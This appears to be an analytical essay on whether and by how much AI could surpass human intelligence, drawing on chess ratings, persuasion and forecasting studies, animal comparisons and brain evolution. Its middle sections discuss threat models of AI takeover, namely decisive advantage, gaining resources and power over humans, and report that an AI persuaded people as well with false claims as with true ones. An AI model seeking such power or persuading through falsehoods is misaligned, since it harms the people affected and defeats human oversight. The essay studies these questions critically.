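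An engine can be a rook better than its opponent in blitz and still be only about 700 Elo points ahead, because Elo ratings depend only on results. The size of the gap therefore depends on the rules of the game. If a coin toss decided half of all chess games, the better player could win at most 75% of the time, so even a perfect player could never be more than 191 points ahead of anyone. If ratings instead counted only the winner of each 25-game match, and there were no draws, a player with a 100-point lead, who wins 64% of single games, would win 93% of matches. The lead would become about 440 points, even though nobody was playing any better or worse.

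For the same reason, we can't infer from 700 points in chess how much room for improvement there is in science or politics. A beginner's rating is also a poor measure of intelligence, since someone rated 300 has barely learned the game and much of the distance to Carlsen reflects practice. Vinding's example does show that the best humans can be fairly close to a ceiling, at least by one reasonable measure, on a task people have practised for centuries.

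### A prediction about open-ended work

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are few practical tasks on which AI could far surpass people as it does in chess. They attribute the machines' advantage in chess to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas. In many other tasks, they expect people to be close to the "irreducible error", the error due to chance, which no forecaster or planner could remove.

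Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The humans in this comparison may work in teams and use simple automated tools. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the predictions need some refinement, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

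*AI is not normal technology* objects that people were not held back by speed in predicting protein shapes or proving theorems, but had reached a human limit rather than an irreducible one. It also questions whether anyone with limited understanding can judge how random the world is. That is a fair warning, but the same ignorance also prevents anyone from knowing that there is a lot of room left for improvement.

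### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

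The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
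|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about one and a half times that of the uncoached debaters. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

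Most of the AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right to single out speed as a human weakness, but speed matters in more areas than they expected.

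Their actual prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests, and it has not been refuted so far. They had already dismissed tests in which people give a small bonus to charity, since people often do that anyway. The debaters also worked alone and could not paste in prepared text, a restriction that Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge may have slowed them down. A team with good prepared arguments might close part of the gap.

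The effects also faded, which the researchers could learn only by waiting. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Forecasting

AI caught up with human forecasters sooner than expected. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. That September, an AI won the platform's seasonal cup against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning AI's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

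The cup doesn't settle how AI compares with the best humans, because the entrants are not necessarily the strongest forecasters and the questions cover only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes such tournaments as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. It also reports that in July AI matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that some of the benchmark's questions are about things like share prices and temperatures, for which AI has plenty of historical data. Experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse than top humans at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

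If people are already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving, so AI matching humans doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* predicts that we will know within a year or two whether AI stops there, and gives a 70% chance that it will go far beyond the best humans. The main evidence against this is a 2010 study of sports results and film revenues, in which prediction markets were only 3% to 6% more accurate than simple statistical models.

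The blog replies that sports are unusually hard to predict because leagues deliberately keep their teams evenly matched. It compares Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. The markets in the sports study improved on this by 0.04, while Metaculus's professionals, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, improve on it by 0.13. The professionals' remaining score is about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of that is due to chance and so couldn't be removed by better forecasting.

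The blog uses three loose analogies, one of them with chess handicaps, to guess how good the best possible forecaster might be. By this estimate, if a prediction market gives a 50% chance to something that will happen, the best possible forecaster would, on average, give it between 54% and 62%. The author admits the calculation is rough. If it is anywhere near right, a forecaster could be far more skilled than any human and still be unsure about most of the questions people care about.

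### Mathematics

Chance doesn't limit mathematics in the same way, because a proof is either right or wrong. But any test of mathematical ability has a ceiling, because a machine may eventually solve every problem on it.

A perfect score on a test doesn't put an upper bound on a machine's ability, because a system that barely solves the hardest problem and one that solves it easily both score 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare benchmarks to false summits, which look like the top of a mountain until climbers reach them and see that it continues. The comparison is consistent with both their position and the opposite one, since a perfect score can't show how much further ability could go.

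Unsolved problems are a better test of whether AI has passed the best humans. *AI is not normal technology* mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which mathematicians had not managed to do. A result like this shows that the model did better on that problem than everyone who had tried it, but one disproof can't show how much better the model is.

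## Comparisons with chimpanzees, mice and ants

No test shows how far machine intelligence could exceed human intelligence, so many writers illustrate the gap by comparing humans with other animals. They suggest that a superintelligence would be to humans what humans are to a chimpanzee, a mouse or an ant. Writers use this analogy to support several claims, each of which needs different evidence.

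### From a mouse to a tiger

In his essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein close together near the left end of a line that continues to the right. He spaces them by how much their brains differ in design. Einstein and the village idiot have brains with the same parts and perhaps a few minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. When Yudkowsky showed the drawing to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter at a conference in 2006, Hofstadter said that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky puts Jupiter brains, Matrioshka brains and various minds from science fiction at that end, though he admits that fiction isn't evidence.

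In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a machine superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He expects machines to reach this level through Good's intelligence explosion, with each generation more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed amount.

Bostrom suggests in his 2014 book that a superintelligent AI might be smart in the way an average person is smart compared with a beetle or a worm. He also uses animals to explain what he means by quality of thought. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a quality superintelligence could do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice. The difference would resemble the one between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular cognitive ability.

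In *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, the blogger Tim Urban (2015) ranks species by intelligence on a staircase and asks readers to imagine a machine two steps above humans, as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees. A chimpanzee can know what a skyscraper looks like, he writes, but will never understand that people built it. In the same way, he argues, we could never comprehend what that machine can do, even if it tried to explain. He compares the gap between us and a machine near the top of the staircase to the gap between ants and us, and he expects superintelligence to go far beyond the top.

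The computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people could keep their autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. He calls this the gorilla problem in a passage from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in a Cato Institute review. Russell compares people in that world to gorillas, whose ancestors accidentally gave rise to the human lineage and who now have no future except what humans allow them.

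*You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026) compares AI to an animal stronger than its owner. Smith's pet rabbit once bit his finger by accident, and he notes that a tiger's bite would have killed him. He says this is why people generally keep pets that are smaller and weaker than themselves, but that with AI, people will be sleeping next to a tiger for the rest of their lives.

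### Four claims in one comparison

These comparisons can convey up to four claims about a future machine:

| Claim | What the machine would be like | Who uses an animal to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Greater ability | It does intellectual tasks far better than people | Yudkowsky, Chalmers, Bostrom, Urban |
| Incomprehensibility | It does things people could not understand even with an explanation | Urban |
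| Greater power | It can decide what happens to people | Russell, Smith |
| Indifferent treatment | It cares about people as little as people care about ants | Anyone who answers hopes of trading with AI by saying "we don't trade with ants" |

The four relations often occur separately, even though humans stand in all four to ants. A chess engine can beat every grandmaster and still have no power over any of them. A tiger has power over an unarmed person without being more intelligent. Smith's rabbit depends on him completely, yet he looks after it and is fond of it.

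A mind can be hard for us to understand without being more capable than ours. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that people struggle even to make sense of an octopus's goals, because its life is so different from ours.

Urban infers incomprehensibility directly from a gap in ability. The skyscraper example illustrates a limit on what chimpanzees can grasp, but the size of the gap doesn't settle whether human understanding has a similar limit.

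### Whether abilities fall into one order

Yudkowsky's line, Urban's staircase and Chalmers's definition all require a scale with measurable distances. Chalmers acknowledges that his argument assumes such a scale. He also accepts, much as Walsh does, that the argument could fail on a logarithmic scale, so he restricts it to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence reasonably well.

The blog Slate Star Codex tests Yudkowsky's line with the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. The quotient is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if measured by subtraction (5 points against 2), but smaller if measured by division (a factor of 3 against a factor of 5). The blog leaves open which comparison to use, and the quotient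 is only a loose guide to intelligence.

Games can test the human part of Yudkowsky's line. If the village idiot and Einstein are close together, AI should pass quickly from one level to the other. Vinding noted that chess programs needed more than four decades, and Slate Star Codex cites data from Katja Grace of AI Impacts that put the time at about fifty years. In Go, by contrast, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest within a year, according to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024).

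But professionals are only the top of the human range. In 1997 the best Go program, given a head start of 11 stones, beat an eleven-year-old, and no program reached professional level for another 18 years.

Grace argues that harmful mutations make people's abilities vary widely even though their brains have nearly the same design. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but we can learn little from the damage about how hard the machine was to design or would be to improve. If she is right, Yudkowsky and Hofstadter could both be correct, because Einstein and the village idiot would be close together in brain design but far apart in performance.

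Nobody has said how to measure distance on the scale of brain design. Yudkowsky notes that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. A commenter on the original Overcoming Bias post replied that a mouse has all three as well. If sharing these structures makes two brains close, a mouse's brain is also close to Einstein's.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, which becomes more general as the range of goals and environments grows. To measure this with one number, someone has to list the kinds of task, decide how much each one counts and combine the scores. There is no correct way to do this, so two equally reasonable methods can rank the same minds differently.

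Whether a machine or a person scores higher overall can depend on how much each task counts. Suppose a machine scores 90 in mathematics and 20 at handling unfamiliar objects, while a person scores 50 and 80. If both tasks count equally, the person averages 65 and the machine 55. If mathematics counts three times as much, the machine averages 72.5 and the person 57.5.

Comparisons between species make the problem worse, because each species is good at what its way of life requires. Bostrom himself notes that bats interpret sonar signals better than people do. Chimpanzees reportedly outperform humans on some working memory tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people can't sense electrical fields in water, and ask why humans rather than apes should be the standard for general intelligence. Abilities that go together in one species may not go together in another. For example, a high IQ test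 score may be evidence of a person's other abilities but not of a language model's.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with a mixture of superhuman strengths and surprising weaknesses. Their main example is image recognition, where changes to a picture that no human would notice can make a program mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They cite Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that such programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. They compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence, so their view doesn't support dismissing AI because of one absurd mistake.

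A defender of the concept of superintelligence can reply that ranking a machine above people doesn't require a common scale if the machine is better at every task. If it scores higher on every item in the list, its total is also higher, whatever positive weights the items get. MIRI defines superintelligence roughly as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. It also expects weak AI systems to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, so it agrees with Chilson and Schwitzgebel about today's systems but not about later ones.

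This reply applies to only some conceptions of intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a forum post, criticizes Bostrom's book for switching between several of them. One defines intelligence as the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can, and another treats it as a quantity on a single dimension. A machine that was best at every task would meet the first definition, and no one would need to measure its intelligence on a single scale to show this.

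A machine that is better than humans at every task isn't necessarily much better. It could beat the best humans by only 1% on each one, which would be nothing like the gap between a human and a mouse. Humans also aren't better than other animals at every task, so the usual comparisons with animals aren't examples of being better at everything.

It is hard to say whether a machine will ever outperform people at every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages as long as human minds work differently from AI. Smith disagrees that such differences matter. A submarine doesn't move its fins like a fish, but it goes faster than any fish. This shows that a different design can be better at a particular task, but it is weak evidence that one design can be better at every task, since a submarine can't feed itself or swim through a coral reef.

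Chalmers avoids the problem by replacing intelligence with two specific capacities. The first improves itself, as programming ability might if better programmers could build still better ones. The second is something we care about, such as skill at scientific reasoning, that rises along with the first. If both conditions hold for some type of machine, the second capacity could grow enormously, whether or not anyone has defined general intelligence. But each pairing needs its own evidence. Chalmers finds it more plausible that scientific ability would rise in this way than that the ability to be happy would.

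### Whether the more intelligent side wins

The comparison with animals seems strongest for power, because humans control what happens to gorillas. In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth.

Humans are a single case, however, and the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for other species that control their rivals through intelligence. Leopards and lions fairly often kill the chimpanzees that share their habitat, though chimpanzees should dominate both if intelligence alone brought control. The author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal in an area controls the others. The post suggests that humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees did not, and that nobody knows whether there is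 another between humans and AI.

Commenters on the post propose several thresholds, including weapons, stored food and, most often, knowledge accumulated over generations. One quotes David Chapman's book *Better without AI*, which points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Chapman thinks the industrial revolution almost certainly did not happen because people became innately more intelligent.

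If humans surpassed other animals by accumulating knowledge, AI might not be able to make a comparable leap over humans. One commenter argues that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so machines could only accumulate it faster than humans do. Another replies that speed might be enough, and imagines being awake only one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual, which is like living among people who are about thirty times faster. After a few such days, this commenter expects to be overwhelmed by the changes.

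In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI may need to be "strongly superior" on only one or two dimensions to have a decisive advantage. They cite as evidence the conquistadors and other human groups that won with small advantages. They add that small advantages can compound very quickly. For example, if two sides started level and one improved its technology by 10% a year and the other by 5%, the first would have a tenfold lead in about fifty years.

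The conquistadors are good evidence that dominance doesn't require a different kind of brain, but this weakens the gorilla comparison. If guns, ships and organisation can give one group power over another with similar brains, we can't tell how much of human power over gorillas comes from intelligence and how much from the technology and organisation humans have built up. The conquistadors also had help from smallpox, which killed many of their opponents, and from the large numbers of local people who resented the Aztecs and fought on the Spanish side.

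An advanced AI would be more like a conquistador than a chimpanzee in one respect, because it would start with most of humanity's recorded knowledge. Chimpanzees had no means of turning their intelligence into weapons. The conquistadors also arrived armed, however, whereas an AI would start with whatever access to machines, money and networks people had given it or it could obtain. A modest advantage in intelligence might therefore be enough or useless, depending on the resources available.

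According to *Superintelligence 8*, another set of notes for the online reading group, Bostrom also thinks that an agent with human intelligence, or with certain strengths in only a few narrow areas, could take over much of the accessible universe. He assumes that the agent is patient, is careful about risks to its own existence and has no opponents. A newly built AI would have billions of potential opponents, so we can learn little from Bostrom's threshold about whether it could overcome them.

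The more intelligent side in a contest doesn't always win. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the example of chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can beat a more intelligent one, whose best response is then to swerve. Chess is a poor model of this because one player's loss is always the other's gain, whereas in chicken a crash is the worst result for both. Still, the more intelligent driver may be the first to think of throwing away the wheel.

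### Why people don't trade with ants

An AI that gained power over people might still find them worth trading with. The usual objection is that people don't trade with ants. Most people who raise it seem to think this is because ants have nothing we want, or because we could simply take it. Grace (2023) considers this explanation broadly wrong, because ants could do a great deal of useful work that nobody can take from them by force.

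They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, look for leaks behind walls, carry glue into small cracks and chase away other insects. They could also simply leave our houses, which would save us the trouble of killing them. Grace estimates what cleaning a small cafeteria would cost:

1. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms.
2. That much sugar costs about $3. Ants normally gather more than they eat themselves, so she allows $5.
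3. A colony of meat ants can strip an animal's carcass in a few weeks. If the animal weighs 1.5 kilograms and the work takes three weeks, the colony moves about 70 grams a day.
4. The crumbs on the cafeteria floor probably weigh less than a bread roll, or about 50 grams.

So the colony could clear the floor for about $5 a day. Grace cites an American rate of $35 an hour for light cleaning, at which $5 would pay a person for less than nine minutes. The numbers are guesses, but the ants could be several times more expensive and still be worth hiring for jobs that people find difficult, such as cleaning pipes.

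According to Grace, we don't hire ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it, and they may lack the concepts or memory to keep an agreement. People already use ants where no agreement is needed, and farmers have relied on them to control pests since about the year 400.

An AI could talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply. A much more intelligent AI might have ideas it could never explain to us, but Grace doesn't think trade requires sharing them. If we could just tell ants to go somewhere else and promise not to kill them, both sides would benefit.

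Grace concedes that the comparison with ants is too favourable to humans in another way. Ants can do many things people can't, while AI may eventually be able to do everything people can. At that point, humans would be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. But she argues that this needn't happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and that people might still have various niche uses for a while.

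This only delays the problem, and horses show how it might end. Horses understood simple commands and worked for food, but their numbers still collapsed in rich countries once engines could do the work more cheaply. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. People need food and land, and an AI that controlled both might use them for something else.

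Grace's example of ants leaving a house has a similar weakness. She is right that even a creature with no skills can offer to leave, but the offer is worth no more to the stronger side than the effort of removing the creature. A more powerful AI would need less effort to remove people.

Grace's argument is therefore strongest for a period when AI is powerful but still needs human work. After that, how AI treated people would depend more on its goals than on what they could offer. The size of the intelligence gap doesn't determine that treatment. For example, people feed their pet rabbits and poison rabbits that eat their crops, though both are equally far below humans on Urban's staircase.

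In Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, Russell says the comparison with gorillas isn't exact, because gorillas didn't consciously design humans. They had no chance to influence what humans would want. People who build an AI do have that chance, although they may not know how to use it.

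## What separates humans from chimpanzees

The analogy between AI surpassing humans and humans surpassing other apes is alarming partly because the difference between us and them seems so small. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, and they decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. If a brain three times larger made that much difference, a machine modestly more intelligent than humans might have effects just as large.

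### The inference from brain size to dominance

In 2017 François Chollet, creator of the deep learning software Keras, published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He wrote that exceptional intelligence doesn't by itself give anyone exceptional power, since people with very high IQs don't take over the world and a clever human raised in the jungle would be only a "hairless ape". In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky tested many of Chollet's arguments by asking whether they would also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. For example, Chollet warned that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them, but by the same reasoning no descendant of an ape could have built rockets.

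The test identifies arguments that would also imply something false. It can't show that the next increase in intelligence will bring as much benefit as the last one did, and Yudkowsky says his reply doesn't try to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

One of his examples even counts against the idea that brains explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He writes that someone from 1517 could study the design of an air conditioner and not see that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how temperature and pressure are related. He then says that a similar but much larger gap separates humans from chimpanzees. But people in 1517 had practically the same brains as people today, so the gap between them and us came from accumulated knowledge.

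Yudkowsky calls a chimpanzee a "smaller brain running the previous generation of software", and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he attributes most of the human advantage to better algorithms. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly when natural selection favors it. He argues that if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had been enough to produce a human, the change would have taken much less than five million years.

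Size matters to his argument because it indicates what extra thinking was worth:

1. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Natural selection should divide energy between organs so that a little more of it does about as much for survival and reproduction in the brain as in, say, the immune system.
2. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, the species would keep the saving, and its brains would shrink.
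3. The brains of our ancestors grew. Better algorithms must therefore have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

Yudkowsky concludes that extra thinking did not bring sharply diminishing returns as apes evolved into humans. He admits that this gives almost no idea of how large the returns were. The returns are also counted in surviving offspring, which is a poor measure of intelligence. Brain size has since stopped increasing, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so he infers that recent evolution has not strongly favored larger brains.

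### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count a brain's neurons by dissolving the tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. Her group's results and some related estimates appear in *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, *The elephant brain in numbers* and *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The ape figures are estimates.

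| | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 8 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| African elephant | More than 250 billion | 5.6 billion |

An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but about 97% of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The cortex is responsible for most perception and planning, and the human cortex has twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee's and nearly three times as many as an elephant's.

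According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, by Herculano-Houzel's group, the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains. It has the expected mass for its number of neurons and the expected ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere, and only its total number of neurons is remarkable. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* summarises her view that our superior abilities might simply reflect that number. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* adds that human brains get so large mainly by continuing to grow at the foetal rate into early infancy, which required changes in how a few regulatory genes work.

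This seems to count against Yudkowsky's view that the difference lies mostly in the algorithms, but it doesn't rule that view out, because scaling rules describe only how many cells a brain has and where they are. Two brains could match on both and still be wired differently. His argument from the slowness of evolution is also inconclusive, because obstacles to growth might have slowed evolution even if bigger brains were all that was needed. Herculano-Houzel's group suggests that a shortage of energy limits brain growth in other apes and that our ancestors overcame it. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* mentions another obstacle, which is that the female pelvis had to change before babies with large heads could be born.

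Neuron counts alone explain little of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports three studies in which the number of cortical neurons varied by 100% or more between individuals. In one of them it ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, and the lowest figure is below the estimate for a chimpanzee. The comparison is loose because the methods differ, but a twofold difference in cortical neurons also exists among people who can talk.

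Brain size is also a weak guide to ability within our species. Yudkowsky gives its correlation with intelligence as about 0.3, and Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* gives 0.2. Size would then account for only 4% to 9% of the variation between people, and childhood nutrition may explain part of that. The encephalisation quotient, which adjusts for body size, is no better as a guide across species. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that it ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, though gorillas are more able.

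### Apes and young children on the same tests

If humans differed from apes only in having more general intelligence, they should do better at every kind of mental task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and had grown up in close contact with people. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks included tracking a reward under cups that changed places, choosing the larger of two amounts and raking in food with a stick. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

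| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and her co-authors conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, which appear before any general superiority over apes. The children in their study had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. On this view, adults can do far more than apes because they spent their childhood learning what their group already knew.

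The tie on physical tasks depends on a single causality trial, in which participants had to use a stick as a tool and 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded but only 23% of the children. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Without the stick trial, the children would lead on physical tasks as a whole by about 73% to 67%. That lead is still small compared with their 38-point lead on social tasks, but about two thirds of the social lead comes from one task, social learning, which consisted of three trials.

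Participants could also score by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which would make real differences in physical skill harder to see. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study shows that a human toddler reasons about objects roughly as well as a much older ape. It doesn't show how far human reasoning would develop later without help from culture.

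People designed and ran all the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that the children were shyer than the apes in the test setting, and that earlier studies found no sign that apes do better when the partner is another ape. Ross (2018), in *Two fallacies in comparisons between humans and non-humans*, warns against inferring intelligence from behaviour without considering what an animal wants, since a chimpanzee that ignores a demonstration may have no interest in copying it.

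Other species make it even harder to rank minds by brain size. Herrmann and her co-authors note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens do about as well as great apes on both kinds of test, though their brains are a small fraction of the size.

### Ayumu's memory for numbers

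Chimpanzees even seem to surpass people at one kind of memory. A chimpanzee called Ayumu learned to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order after blank squares had covered them. According to Science Friday's *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, he could remember five numerals after seeing them for 210 milliseconds. People became less accurate as the time got shorter, but Ayumu didn't. He also beat a British memory champion who could memorise a pack of cards.

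There is only thin evidence for Vinding's claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans. The chimpanzee Ayumu had a great deal of practice, and a later study trained people until they matched him at five numbers. Science Friday adds that he can remember nine numbers with 80% accuracy, which no human had managed when the article appeared. So one trained chimpanzee could equal or beat trained people at one task. That is enough to refute the idea that a brain three times larger must be better at everything, but it doesn't show that chimpanzees in general have better memories.

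### Better reasoning or accumulated culture

Researchers disagree about what let humans pull so far ahead. One explanation is that each human reasons in a way no other animal can. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that animals are good at learning about things they can perceive, but only humans reason about relations in the abstract. A person can see that a key is to a lock as a tin opener is to a tin, though the objects look nothing alike. A pigeon can learn to pick out displays in which all the shapes are the same, but it may be reacting to how varied a display looks, without any idea of sameness.

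Experiments have since found more reasoning in chimpanzees than this suggests. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that they look towards the place where another individual wrongly believes an object is, even though they know it has gone. ThePrint describes a recent paper in which chimpanzees weighed stronger evidence against weaker and drew rational conclusions. But Povinelli and his co-authors argue, in an essay quoted in Language Log's *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"*, that we can't infer that an animal thinks as we do because it behaves as we do, since simpler mental states can produce complex social behaviour. This is a fair warning, but it also makes the claim of a unique human ability hard to refute.

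The children's results on causality give this explanation some support. Herrmann and colleagues allow that the distinctively human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

The other explanation is that humans accumulate knowledge over generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues this in *The Secret of Our Success*, which a commenter summarises under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. European explorers repeatedly died in places where local hunter-gatherers lived well, because the explorers didn't know how to find and prepare the food. Some small, isolated populations lost the ability to make complex things such as boats. The second example is especially useful for separating the effects of culture from those of brains, because these people had the same kind of brain before and after the loss.

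Culture can also explain why brains grew. According to the commenter, cooking and other food preparation allowed our ancestors to have smaller stomachs and larger brains. Larger brains could hold more culture, which made a large brain still more useful. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* contrasts this theory with one in which brains grew because people had to outwit one another. In both theories, brain growth leads to further growth, and either would fit Yudkowsky's finding that larger brains continued to be advantageous.

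*Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a proposal that human babies learn so much from others because they can't move around on their own. A curious young chimpanzee explores alone, while a human infant can do little but watch the adults. If this is right, slow motor development could have started a small difference in learning that grew over a lifetime and then over generations.

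### Vinding's steps from zero to one

Vinding concludes that the usual comparison between chimpanzees, humans and AI is misleading. He names two steps that separate modern humans from chimpanzees. The first is symbolic language, which lets people state and improve theories about things they can't see. The second is cumulative technology. Many animals use sticks and stones, but only humans keep improving their ancestors' inventions.

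Vinding argues that both were steps from zero to one, which nobody can take again. Before physics, nobody could calculate where a planet would be in a century. Physicists can now do this so accurately that even a far more intelligent successor could improve the prediction only slightly. Likewise, biologists can't discover evolution a second time. A future species could use more energy and keep larger records than we do, but he regards these as differences in quantity, like the increases humanity already achieves every year.

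He adds that the two steps happened through culture, between early and modern humans, long after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. He therefore thinks that people who credit the steps to the individual brain will expect too much from a better brain in a single machine, and will overestimate the chance that one AI suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone else.

Vinding's strongest point is about timing, but it also weakens the image of a step. If the change took thousands of years and is still going on, it looks gradual and may go further. Chimpanzees also teach one another some skills, so they aren't quite at zero.

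Differences in quantity can also be very large. Vinding puts humanity's energy use at hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, while the Sun emits about 10<sup>34</sup>, some thirteen orders of magnitude more. A civilisation that used most of that energy would have taken no new step in his sense, but it would be much more than a slightly improved version of ours.

### A brain that can carry culture

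Yudkowsky considered a similar argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, seven years before Vinding's essay. He granted that nobody should credit brains with what writing and large populations achieved, but replied that culture itself depends on the brain. He writes that chimpanzees who could pass skills directly to one another would probably still not understand linear algebra "even in a million years".

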